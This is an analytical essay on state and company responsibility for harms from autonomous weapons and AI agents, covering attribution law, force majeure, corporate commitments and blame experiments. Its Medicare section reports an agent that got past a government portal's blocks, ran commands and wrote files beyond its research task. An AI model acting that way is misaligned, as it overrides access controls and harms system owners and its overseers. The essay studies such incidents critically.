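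### The weapon as something like an organ

Pacholska (2022) makes a more radical suggestion in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, but only about what she calls fully autonomous weapons. These could change their own rules of operation beyond a framework that people had set, and nobody could stop them once they had begun to engage a target. No such weapon exists, and many military experts regard the idea as fantasy.

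Pacholska thinks existing law could cover even these weapons. A commander who deployed one would be an organ of the state, and the deployment would be the wrongful conduct. But she finds this unfair to some commanders. A commander might use a complicated weapon that had passed its legal review, in conditions like those of its tests, and it might still attack civilians. Holding the state responsible would then require calling the commander's conduct wrongful, and the commander might face military justice.

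To avoid this, she proposes reading Article 4 as if it covered "organs or agents" and treating the weapon as an agent. The Commission's commentaries on the Articles often use that phrase. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska admits that the Court had humans in mind, but sees nothing in the definition that rules out objects. The machine would acquire no rights or duties, and the state would answer for it as it does for its organs. She acknowledges that this is a proposal for what the law could become, not current law.

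The word "person" is an obvious difficulty. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), objects that the Articles are built around human conduct throughout, and that Pacholska shows only that nothing forbids her reading, without giving it a legal basis. Her worry about commanders also seems overstated. She herself writes that a state can be found responsible without proof that any person was culpable. If so, a government could accept responsibility for the strike without blaming a careful commander or reclassifying the weapon.

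### If a system escapes human control

Jaemin Lee, another international lawyer, regards attribution as unsettled. As Gupta presents his view, AI systems may one day escape human control so far that they warrant legal personality of their own. Holding owners responsible for actions they neither knew of nor controlled would then be problematic. Lee concludes that state responsibility will depend on how lawyers settle the "nature of AI". He also suggests that an AI system might count as an organ or entity of the state if the state had delegated authority to it.

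His worry is more plausible for software than for drones. A loitering munition soon runs out of power, and people choose roughly where and when it will fly. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes hacking tools and self-spreading malware that can move across networks within seconds, faster than operators can monitor or control them. If such software also chose its own targets, it could attack a country its makers never considered.

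Gupta replies that lawyers can trace the acts of today's systems to the people who deploy and use them, so current law is sufficient. He is less confident about fully autonomous systems. Article 7 would not help, he argues, because it extends to a commander who exceeds orders and not to a machine that does. For those systems he falls back on a state's duty to prevent harm to others, and he concedes that Lee may eventually be right. (Gupta also writes that Boutin absolves the state when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate. Her article does not support this, since it offers Article 8 for precisely that case.)

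Gupta's point about Article 7 is correct only if the machine's behaviour is a separate act that needs attributing. Gaeta does not treat it as one, so her account doesn't need Article 7 to cover the machine. If a military unit releases malware, the release is the state's act, wherever the malware goes next. Gaeta's account is more convincing, partly because it follows the Commission's own explanation of attribution, and partly because the alternative would give armies more legal protection for using weapons that are harder to understand. Armies already disclose little about how they conduct attacks, and under the alternative they could also disown whatever their software did for reasons nobody can explain.

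Causation can still matter under her theory. She notes that a particular rule may require a causal link between the act and some damage, and the accuser then has to prove that link to show a breach. Proving it might be difficult when malware has spread through a dozen networks, even if everyone agrees whose malware it was.

### Owning the strike and denying the breach

The core of humanitarian law's rule of distinction is that parties to a conflict must not make civilians the object of an attack. Lawyers haven't settled whether an attacker breaks this rule by hitting civilians in the honest and reasonable belief that they are fighters. Pacholska remarks that the question has received surprisingly little attention in the 44 years since the Additional Protocols came into force.

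Some scholars hold that the attacker's belief is irrelevant. The basic rule in the First Additional Protocol does not mention intent, but the Protocol's list of grave breaches includes attacking civilians "wilfully". They argue that the drafters would have mentioned intent in the basic rule too if they had wanted to require it. Gaeta also thinks that an attack made by honest mistake is still a violation.

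Others reply that directing an attack at somebody means intending them as the target, so an attacker who reasonably mistakes civilians for combatants has not directed an attack at civilians. Pacholska finds this view "defensible" and cites two rulings for it. In 2005, a commission on claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to hold Eritrea responsible for civilian property that its shells had destroyed, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017, the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions, and Pacholska knows of no clear state practice against them.

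This is weak authority, as she partly concedes. The High Court's sentence may have been unnecessary to its ruling, and the Eritrean case was not clearly about mistaken identity. Shells aimed at soldiers can destroy nearby houses without breaching the rule of distinction, so the award offers little guidance on a gunner who aims at a house because he mistakes it for a barracks. Still, a government that wants to deny a breach needs only a respectable argument, and these cases give it one.

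A state can even pay the victims without weakening that argument. States often compensate civilians *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal responsibility. Some scholars infer from such payments that honest mistakes are lawful. Pacholska rejects this because states also pay *ex gratia* after obvious violations. An outsider therefore can't tell from a payment whether the government thinks it broke the law.

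An honest mistake does not excuse a careless attacker. The separate rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. In 2015, an American aircraft struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, though the crew did not mean to attack a hospital. Pacholska uses the case to illustrate that lawyers commonly regard an unintentional attack on civilians as a violation of both rules if it results from a failure to take precautions.

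Pacholska then constructs a case to show where autonomy makes a difference. An automatic defence system guards a military base. At night, villagers fleeing an attack come towards the base through the fields, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. The system identifies them as a threat. In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm hostile intent, and he authorises fire. If he could not feasibly have done more to verify the target, she finds no breach. In the other variant, a fully autonomous system fires without any further check. More verification was possible, so the state has breached both precaution and distinction.

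The same villagers die in both variants, but only the state that asked a person to check has a defence. This gives governments a legal reason to keep people involved, as many of their promises about autonomous weapons require. It also gives them a reason to settle for a superficial check. Boutin warns that an operator who can't properly assess the software's suggestions will tend to follow them. Such an approval is poor evidence that anyone verified the target, but it leaves a record that a person agreed.

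Zigane argues that the harm to civilians from Israel's use of AI in Gaza violated the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and she cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a targeting system. She attributes the conduct to Israel in a few sentences, and nobody is likely to contest that attribution. But harm to civilians does not prove a breach by itself. A government that reads intent into the rules would want to know what its officers believed about each target and how they had checked. The army has that information, and Gaeta notes that it is often too sensitive for armies to disclose.

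### Force majeure and the choice to deploy

A state that has committed a breach may still have an excuse. The most likely one for a malfunctioning weapon is force majeure. Article 23 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that made compliance "materially impossible". The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state has assumed the risk of it.

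Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, applies these conditions to autonomous weapons. Some lawyers think that a party's responsibility for "all acts" of its armed forces rules out force majeure in war. Albader responds with a dispute between France and Greece over French lighthouses that Greece requisitioned in 1915 and that enemy action later destroyed. The arbitrators relied on force majeure to reject France's claim for restitution, even though the destruction happened in wartime.

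Two other examples show how narrow the excuse is. In 1906, French officers at firing practice on a warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship. France was responsible because the officers had been negligent, and it paid reparation. By contrast, the Commission accepted that force majeure might cover bombs that fall by accident from an aircraft in distress. Albader adds that this holds only if the crew could not have avoided the distress.

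A government would probably say that its weapon's failure was unforeseeable. Albader replies that everyone already knows such weapons can fail. In 2007, a semi-autonomous weapon used by the South African army malfunctioned and killed several of the army's own soldiers. Military planners also know that hackers might take over a weapon. Although Albader does not use it, the Political Declaration on military AI could help to defeat this legal excuse without being legally binding itself. Governments that pledged to be able to switch off systems showing unintended behaviour can hardly claim that they did not foresee such behaviour.

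Albader's main objection is that the state chose to deploy the weapon and so assumed the risk. She compares this to a treaty that makes a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by a space object it launches. She fears that without such a rule, governments would plead force majeure every time.

The same objection would apply to bombers. States choose to fly them, and they sometimes get into distress, but the Commission did not treat every flight as an acceptance of that risk. The comparison with space weakens her argument, because states agreed to that liability in a treaty and have signed nothing similar for weapons. Her argument that states *ought* to accept the risk is stronger.

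A more modest objection to force majeure is enough for most cases. A storm that cripples an aircraft is an outside event, but a weapon whose recognition software mistakes a bus for a tank is working as its makers built it, and the army could have complied with the law by not launching it. Gaeta thinks the conditions for force majeure would be hard to meet. Pacholska is slightly more open to the defense. She distinguishes a simple mechanical malfunction, which she says usually counts as force majeure, from a design fault that the state overlooked.

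### An ambulance, hit for three different reasons

Suppose soldiers launch a loitering munition at an enemy armoured vehicle. It destroys a marked ambulance instead and kills the crew. The Geneva Conventions give medical vehicles special protection, but the rules of distinction and precaution are enough to show how the legal result depends on what caused the strike.

An operator watching video from the munition sees a large vehicle through smoke, mistakes it for a troop carrier and confirms the target. The strike is attributable to the state under Article 4, and remains so under Article 7 even if the operator's orders required a second opinion and he didn't ask for one.

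If the munition could have circled for another minute until the smoke cleared, he failed to take a feasible precaution and the state is in breach. If he had done everything he could, Gaeta would still find that the state had violated distinction, while Pacholska defends the view that it had not. Force majeure would not excuse the state, because no irresistible force made him press the button.

**Malfunction.** This time the operator correctly identifies the armoured vehicle and approves it as the target, but a steering fin jams in flight and the munition crashes into an ambulance 200 metres away. Attribution is just as simple, because soldiers launched the attack and the fin was part of their weapon.

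A breach is harder to establish here than in the operator's case. Nobody aimed at the ambulance, and Pacholska notes that lawyers traditionally do not regard harm from a technical error as a breach of humanitarian law. Albader disagrees, holding that a state is always responsible when its weapons malfunction. If the army knew these fins tended to jam, or had skipped maintenance, it failed to take precautions and is in breach on either view.

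This is also the version in which force majeure could plausibly succeed. For example, if lightning had damaged the fin in clear weather, the state could point to an outside event it neither controlled nor expected. Albader would still reject the excuse because the state chose to launch. Poor maintenance would defeat the excuse under any interpretation.

**Unforeseen learned behaviour.** The developers trained the munition's software on footage from an earlier war. Without their noticing, it learned that a vehicle racing towards a fresh explosion is usually military. The army never tested it with an ambulance arriving after a blast. When soldiers launch the munition in autonomous mode, it selects the ambulance as its target.

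The act is still attributable to the state. Gaeta would base attribution on the soldiers who launched the munition, and Boutin on the commanders who decided to use it and set its limits. Pacholska's organ theory isn't needed, because the munition did not rewrite its rules after launch. Lee's doubts don't apply either, because people decided where and when it would search for targets.

The state would find it harder to contest breach here than in the operator's case, because nobody held any belief, mistaken or not, about this particular vehicle. It would have to argue instead that the commander reasonably believed the weapon could recognise an ambulance. If a person could have checked the target over a video link, Pacholska's reasoning about the villagers points to a breach. If there was no link, the state will say that checking was not feasible. The obvious reply is that the commander could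 have chosen another weapon.

Pacholska also quotes the view that commanders who can't foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet their obligations. Taken literally, this rules out almost any weapon that learns, since no test can cover every situation. A tribunal would more likely consider how thorough the tests were and whether the commander had good reason to trust them. That makes a breach likely but not certain. Force majeure fails because errors of this kind are well known, even if nobody foresaw this exact one, and because the software did what its training had taught it to do.

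The state may also have broken the law years before the strike. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires parties to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful. Boutin argues that a state can breach such duties while developing or buying a weapon, before it has harmed anyone. If the defence ministry never reviewed the weapon, an accuser could establish that breach without proving what anyone believed on the day of the strike.

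A strike on a second ambulance would change the analysis considerably. Every munition of the same type probably runs the same software, so the army now has reason to expect the same error from the others. If it keeps launching them unchanged, it can no longer call the mistake reasonable. Gaeta thinks a person who attacks with a weapon already known for unintended engagements might even have the intent that a war crime requires.

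A treaty requiring a person to approve every target would change these results. The operator who misread the video and the one whose munition had a faulty fin would both have complied. The autonomous strike would be a breach whether or not it also violated distinction, and the commander's honest belief in the software would be irrelevant. Lawyers would have much less to dispute, but the accused government would still hold the log that shows whether anyone approved the target.

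## When the system belongs to a company

Attribution was the easy part of the ambulance example because soldiers had launched the munition. The engineers at a private AI company, however, are not organs of any state under Article 4. Under international law, a state is not by default responsible for what private people and firms do, even on its own territory. Suppose an American lab's agent (a program that pursues a task by itself, such as by browsing websites and running code) breaks into a foreign ministry's server. The ministry has a complaint against the lab. To have one against the United States, it must show either that the lab was acting for the government or that the government neglected a duty of its own.

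### How a company's conduct can become its state's

Article 5 of the International Law Commission's Articles covers firms that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's commentary mentions private companies that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Article 5 would also cover a lab that the law had empowered to screen visa applicants with an AI agent. Under Article 7, the state would be responsible for the screening even if the lab went beyond its authority. The state would not be responsible for the lab's commercial chatbot, and an ordinary contract to supply software to a ministry does not delegate public power.

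Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state if the person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its "direction or control", whatever their formal status. When a state owns or founded a company, the company's conduct is attributed to it under this article only if the state used its position to bring about that conduct.

Under Article 11, conduct can also become an act of the state after the event, if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The classic case is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, but it held in 1980 that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state when Ayatollah Khomeini publicly approved it and decided to continue it. The commentary distinguishes adoption from mere approval. If a lab's agent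 stole a rival country's chip designs, the president would probably not adopt the theft by praising the lab, but might well do so by announcing that the government would keep the designs and that the lab's work was now national policy.

### The effective control test

Before the Commission finished its Articles, the Court had already decided how much control Article 8 requires. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held in 1986 that even a decisive American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their campaign would not by itself make their crimes American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed those crimes. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including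 arming and training the rebels.

In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this too strict and proposed "overall control" for organised armed groups. A state has overall control if it funds or equips a group and helps to plan its general activity. The Court kept to effective control in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide.

By that standard, a government can buy a lab's models, help it find electricity and protect it from foreign competitors without being responsible for what the lab does, as long as it doesn't control the lab's operations.

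Suppose an intelligence agency hires a lab to enter one foreign server. Its officers sit with the engineers, decide when the agent runs and can stop it at any time. The agent breaks into a hospital network instead, which neither the agency nor the lab wanted. The Commission's commentary addresses a similar case. When people act under a state's effective control, their conduct is attributable to the state even if they ignored particular instructions. An agent isn't a person, so the argument has to rest on the engineers' conduct, much as Gaeta's rests on that of the soldiers who launch a weapon. The engineers carried out an operation that the state controlled, and the software's behaviour was part of that operation, so the state would still be responsible even though the lab lost control of its agent.

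Suppose the agency only asks the lab for a report on foreign hospital spending, compiled from public sources. A website blocks the lab's agent from getting data, and the agent breaks in. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully, so the break-in would probably count as the lab's act alone. If the agency's own staff had run the same agent on the same task, the break-in would be the state's act under Article 4.

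This result is awkward because it rewards a government for outsourcing work to software that nobody fully controls. A court might resist it if the agency knew that the agent tended to break in when refused access, since an instruction to use public sources would then mean little. No international court has ruled on a case like either of these.

### A state's duty to prevent harm

Due diligence avoids most of these problems because it concerns the state's own conduct. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The Court wrote that states have a duty not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

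In a second case, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. But the tribunal limited the principle to injuries that were "of serious consequence" and proven by clear and convincing evidence.

A state meets this duty if it takes reasonable steps, even if they fail. In the Srebrenica case, the Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. But it found that Serbia had broken its separate treaty duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia knew of the danger, had influence over the killers and did nothing.

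An article in Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, applies the idea to AI agents. States would have to try to prevent or mitigate the harm that agents developed or deployed on their territory might do to governments, companies and individuals abroad, whether through misuse or malfunction. The article says that international law "arguably" imposes this duty. UN members have accepted a similar rule for cyberspace only as a voluntary norm. The United States, which has the most leading AI companies, told a UN expert group in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice to support a general legal obligation. It therefore disputes the rule that would matter most if one of those companies' agents did damage abroad.

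### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government system. Much of the detail comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises them.

OpenAI was evaluating an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on the 19th in Canberra), the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, which the agency Services Australia runs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal repeatedly blocked requests from the agent, which "found a way around those blocks"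 (Republic World, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*). The agent ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare incident, and at first neither did OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed the Medicare incident only after it then began searching through billions of past runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August.

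On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon. It reached Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, on 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. The tabled documents show that the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. On 24 September, Australian time, Albanese made the breach public in New York. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that he had just told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern".

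OpenAI apologised on 29 September and again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

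Australia depended heavily on OpenAI for its evidence. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later, Marles described the agent's dealings with three other websites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That description is hard to reconcile with the tabled documents, which describe the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute.

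### Whom Australian ministers blamed

Albanese and Marles blamed OpenAI. Albanese complained most sharply that the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government and had done so in an unacceptable way. Marles was more concerned with the agent's behaviour. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the American network ABC News, reports that he compared the portal to a low fence that the agent had climbed. "The point is it was unintended," he said. "It wasn't asked to."

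A government accused over an autonomous weapon might use the same words to defend itself. Marles used them as an accusation, because a company that can't predict what its agent will do should worry people more than one whose agent follows orders. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke made a similar point in November, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

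The Australian government still faced some questions about its own conduct. Albanese said the inquiry would look at why Australian security agencies had missed the breach, and Gallagher had the data moved off a dated system. But the government published only the review's recommendations, not its findings, so the public can't see how the reviewers judged government agencies.

No minister appears to have publicly blamed Washington. Marles called the incident a warning about technology developed "without safeguards and without guardrails", which could be read as criticism of whoever failed to require them, but he named no government. Australia had other reasons for restraint. The United States is its main ally, and The Straits Times reports that the Labor government is keen to attract investment from American AI companies. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident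 spojený s OpenAI*, relaying Reuters, describes increased tension with American technology companies, not with the American government.

The legal case against Washington would also have been weak. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI was exercising government powers or that American officials ordered or controlled the evaluation, and Albanese assumed that the research had a commercial purpose. Washington never adopted the break-in as its own. Even if it had, the case would have been uncertain because states disagree about whether entering a foreign server without damaging it violates international law.

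Due diligence comes closest, but it usually covers only serious harm that the state could have prevented, and a complaint would have struggled on both points. Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, and the American government could hardly have prevented a break-in that OpenAI did not discover until August. The second defence gets weaker with every incident, because a home state that has read about the earlier ones can no longer say it had no warning. Engadget describes earlier attempts by OpenAI's agents to get into a university library in New Mexico and a public data site, both in May, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

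### What has happened since

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes the main proposals, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another to protect companies that report promptly. The Attorney-General's Department is also to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This standard is much the same as due diligence, but it applies to the developer instead of its state, and a national court could enforce it.

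OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) calls this unclear. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question remains unresolved.

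The embarrassment may still have changed how the company behaves. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, compared with at least 29 days for the Medicare portal. Public anger can't explain all of the change, because OpenAI had also begun to monitor training in real time and so could find problems sooner. The week before Albanese spoke, it had announced a new framework for disclosing such incidents. A company hoping to influence a coming law also has good reason to behave well for a few months.

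### How companies have kept their own promises

OpenAI's silence in August broke no clear rule. Kwon told the committee that the company had been trying to work out a standard for its "voluntary actions", and ČT24 reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they decided for themselves what to disclose. When companies have made more definite promises, critics have at least been able to point to the wording.

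In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most capable models and how outsiders such as governments are involved, if at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and did not publish a detailed one until more than a month later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its word. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

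The dispute was largely about timing. Google had called the March version "experimental", and the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing anything, which gave Google a reasonable argument about the promise's wording. The lawmakers had the stronger argument about its purpose because, on a plain reading, a promise of openness about risks is of little use if the information comes after the public has started using the model. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google kept selling the model.

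Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani ran a broader test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration had obtained from them, beginning in July 2023. The average score was only a little over half of the available points. For protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

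These scores measure what companies disclosed. A firm with excellent security that it never described would score zero, so a zero is not proof of a broken promise. This matters less for political enforcement, because voters and foreign governments can't reward security they don't know about. High scores also need caution. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and its agent was inside the Medicare portal the following year. The company's good record of publishing policies did not predict whether it could control its models in testing or would promptly admit its failures.

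### Do company promises protect governments?

On 29 September 2026, the date of OpenAI's apology to Australia, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

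An accord like this lets a government deflect some of the blame. If a signatory company's agent does serious damage abroad, officials can say that the company promised to prevent it and let them down. The people who signed the British letter likewise directed their complaint at Google, although their government had helped host the summit and had left the promise without a deadline or anyone to judge whether it was kept.

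But because Trump signed the Accord, critics can also ask him what the auditors found, whether the overseer read it, and why the administration thought a promise was enough when it could have asked Congress for a law. The signature does not make the companies' future conduct attributable to the United States under Article 11, since a government can't acknowledge and adopt something that has not happened yet. The signature is more useful as evidence about due diligence. The United States could cite the Accord as a reasonable step to prevent harm, and an injured state could cite it as proof that Washington knew of the danger and settled for a measure it could not enforce.

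The protection probably works best for the first serious breach and badly after that. In 2023 a government could plausibly say that it expected companies to keep their word. Since then, a study has given companies about half marks, and agents have broken into other people's systems. If a government relies on the same kind of promise again, opponents can blame it for that choice without showing that any official ordered or even knew about the agent's conduct. Australia has moved toward a reporting law and a regulator instead, which carries a different political risk. Once these are in place, the next company that stays silent for a month will embarrass the minister in charge as well as itself.

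States could also agree to take responsibility for their companies' conduct, so that a government could not use the company as an excuse. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private entity carries them out, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise the private ones. No AI agreement has such a clause. If the United States had accepted one for frontier AI, Australia could have complained directly to the American government because OpenAI is an American company, without having to show that anybody in Washington instructed OpenAI or controlled its evaluation.

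## Whom the public blames when a machine causes the harm

Voters don't decide whom to blame by the law of state responsibility. They may be furious with a minister over a break-in for which the law holds only a company responsible, or care little about a strike that is plainly the state's act. If they blame the machine, or the sergeant who was supposed to be watching it, a government can lose the legal argument without suffering politically.

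In the earlier formula, *b* is the chance that people hold the government at fault and act on it. If autonomy cut *b* from 0.7 to 0.5 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the punishment would have to be about four times the gain from the breach, up from nearly three times. If autonomy raised *b* to 0.85, a punishment of less than two and a half times the gain would be enough.

Researchers have run many experiments on whom people blame when a machine causes harm, but none appears to have measured how much of the blame people assign to a government. This section therefore uses evidence on operators, commanders and manufacturers as a proxy.

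### Control, choice and the nearest human

People usually excuse someone who could not have prevented a harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she isn't to blame for the damage. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the same principle to machines that learn. Users, designers and owners can't fully predict what these machines will do, so perhaps none of these people deserves blame, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

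Robert Sparrow gave the best-known military example in 2007. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be unfair, much like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If the public reasons this way, it will probably blame governments less as their weapons become more autonomous.

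But people may blame somebody even when nobody deserves it. John Danaher, another philosopher, argues that people who see harm want to punish a culprit, and he calls the mismatch a retribution gap. On his account the blame doesn't disappear, and it may fall on a person who took every precaution. (In an earlier draft of their paper, Kneer and Christen (2023) caution that the psychological evidence for such an inborn urge to punish is mixed.)

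A different prediction follows if the public judges the decision to use the machine. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap AI creates results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology, since people chose to buy the weapon, accept its error rate and deploy it. If voters agree, autonomy should give a government no protection. It might even increase the blame, because the government could not attribute the deaths to a pilot's bad judgement. However, the chapter makes a moral argument and does not show that voters think this way. It mainly warns that leaders will use the machine's outputs as "moral insulation" and stop feeling that the violence is theirs.

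Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, expects people to blame the person closest to the machine. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. If she is right, a government would be safest from blame if it left a person nominally in charge of an autonomous weapon.

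In Bertram Malle and his colleagues' general model of blame, people first consider whether someone caused the harm and did so intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, they consider whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A drone operator who couldn't call off an attack was unable to prevent the harm, but a defence minister who could have demanded another year of tests was able to. The minister's duty is also clearer if the government had publicly promised to keep its weapons under human control. On this model, more autonomy could reduce the blame on the operator and increase it on whoever chose the weapon.

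### Operators and commanders

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, varying how much control a human or the machine had over a drone. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the operator less if the drone was more autonomous. Their confidence in the system's reliability hardly changed, but their interpersonal trust in it, the kind people place in one another, declined.

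So respondents seem to have blamed operators less because operators could do so little. That fits the control principle and counts against the moral crumple zone, at least for weapons that run almost entirely by themselves. But Zwald and colleagues measured blame only for operators. Respondents may have shifted blame to the operators' commanders, the manufacturer or the president, or they may have blamed everyone less.

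A University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, seems to contradict this. It found that when a drone causes unintended harm to civilians, people tend to blame the human element whatever the level of automation. Both findings can be true, because blame on the operator can fall sharply and still exceed blame on the machine. "The human element" is also a broad category that could mean the soldier at the screen or the general who sent the drone. The thesis also found that people struggle to understand what drones with different degrees of autonomy can do, which is a reason to be careful with all such surveys.

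Kneer and Christen also asked about the commander. They turned Sparrow's example into a short story and gave it to 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

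Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The pooled figures come from the 2023 draft.

| Difference between the two versions | United States | Japan | Germany | Pooled |
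|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| General more responsible when the pilot was an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

A *d* of 0.65 is a fairly large effect. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, there is about a 68% chance that a randomly chosen participant who read about the AI rated the general higher than a randomly chosen participant who read the other version. In the United States and Germany, the general's average rating was clearly above the midpoint of the scale only when he had sent the AI. In Japan, it was above the midpoint in both versions.

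This is the best experimental evidence that blame follows the choice to deploy. Together with the result on operators, it suggests that autonomy moves blame up the chain of command. But the AI pilot's average blame rating was also above the midpoint, and the average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions. The total blame was about the same, but in the AI version part of it fell on a machine, which can't be voted out or imprisoned.

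Kneer and Christen's participants were harder on the general when the pilot was an AI, but they still blamed a general who sent an AI less than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. The paper's summary is confusing on this point, because it says that people partly excuse humans "higher up in the chain of command" who work with an autonomous system.

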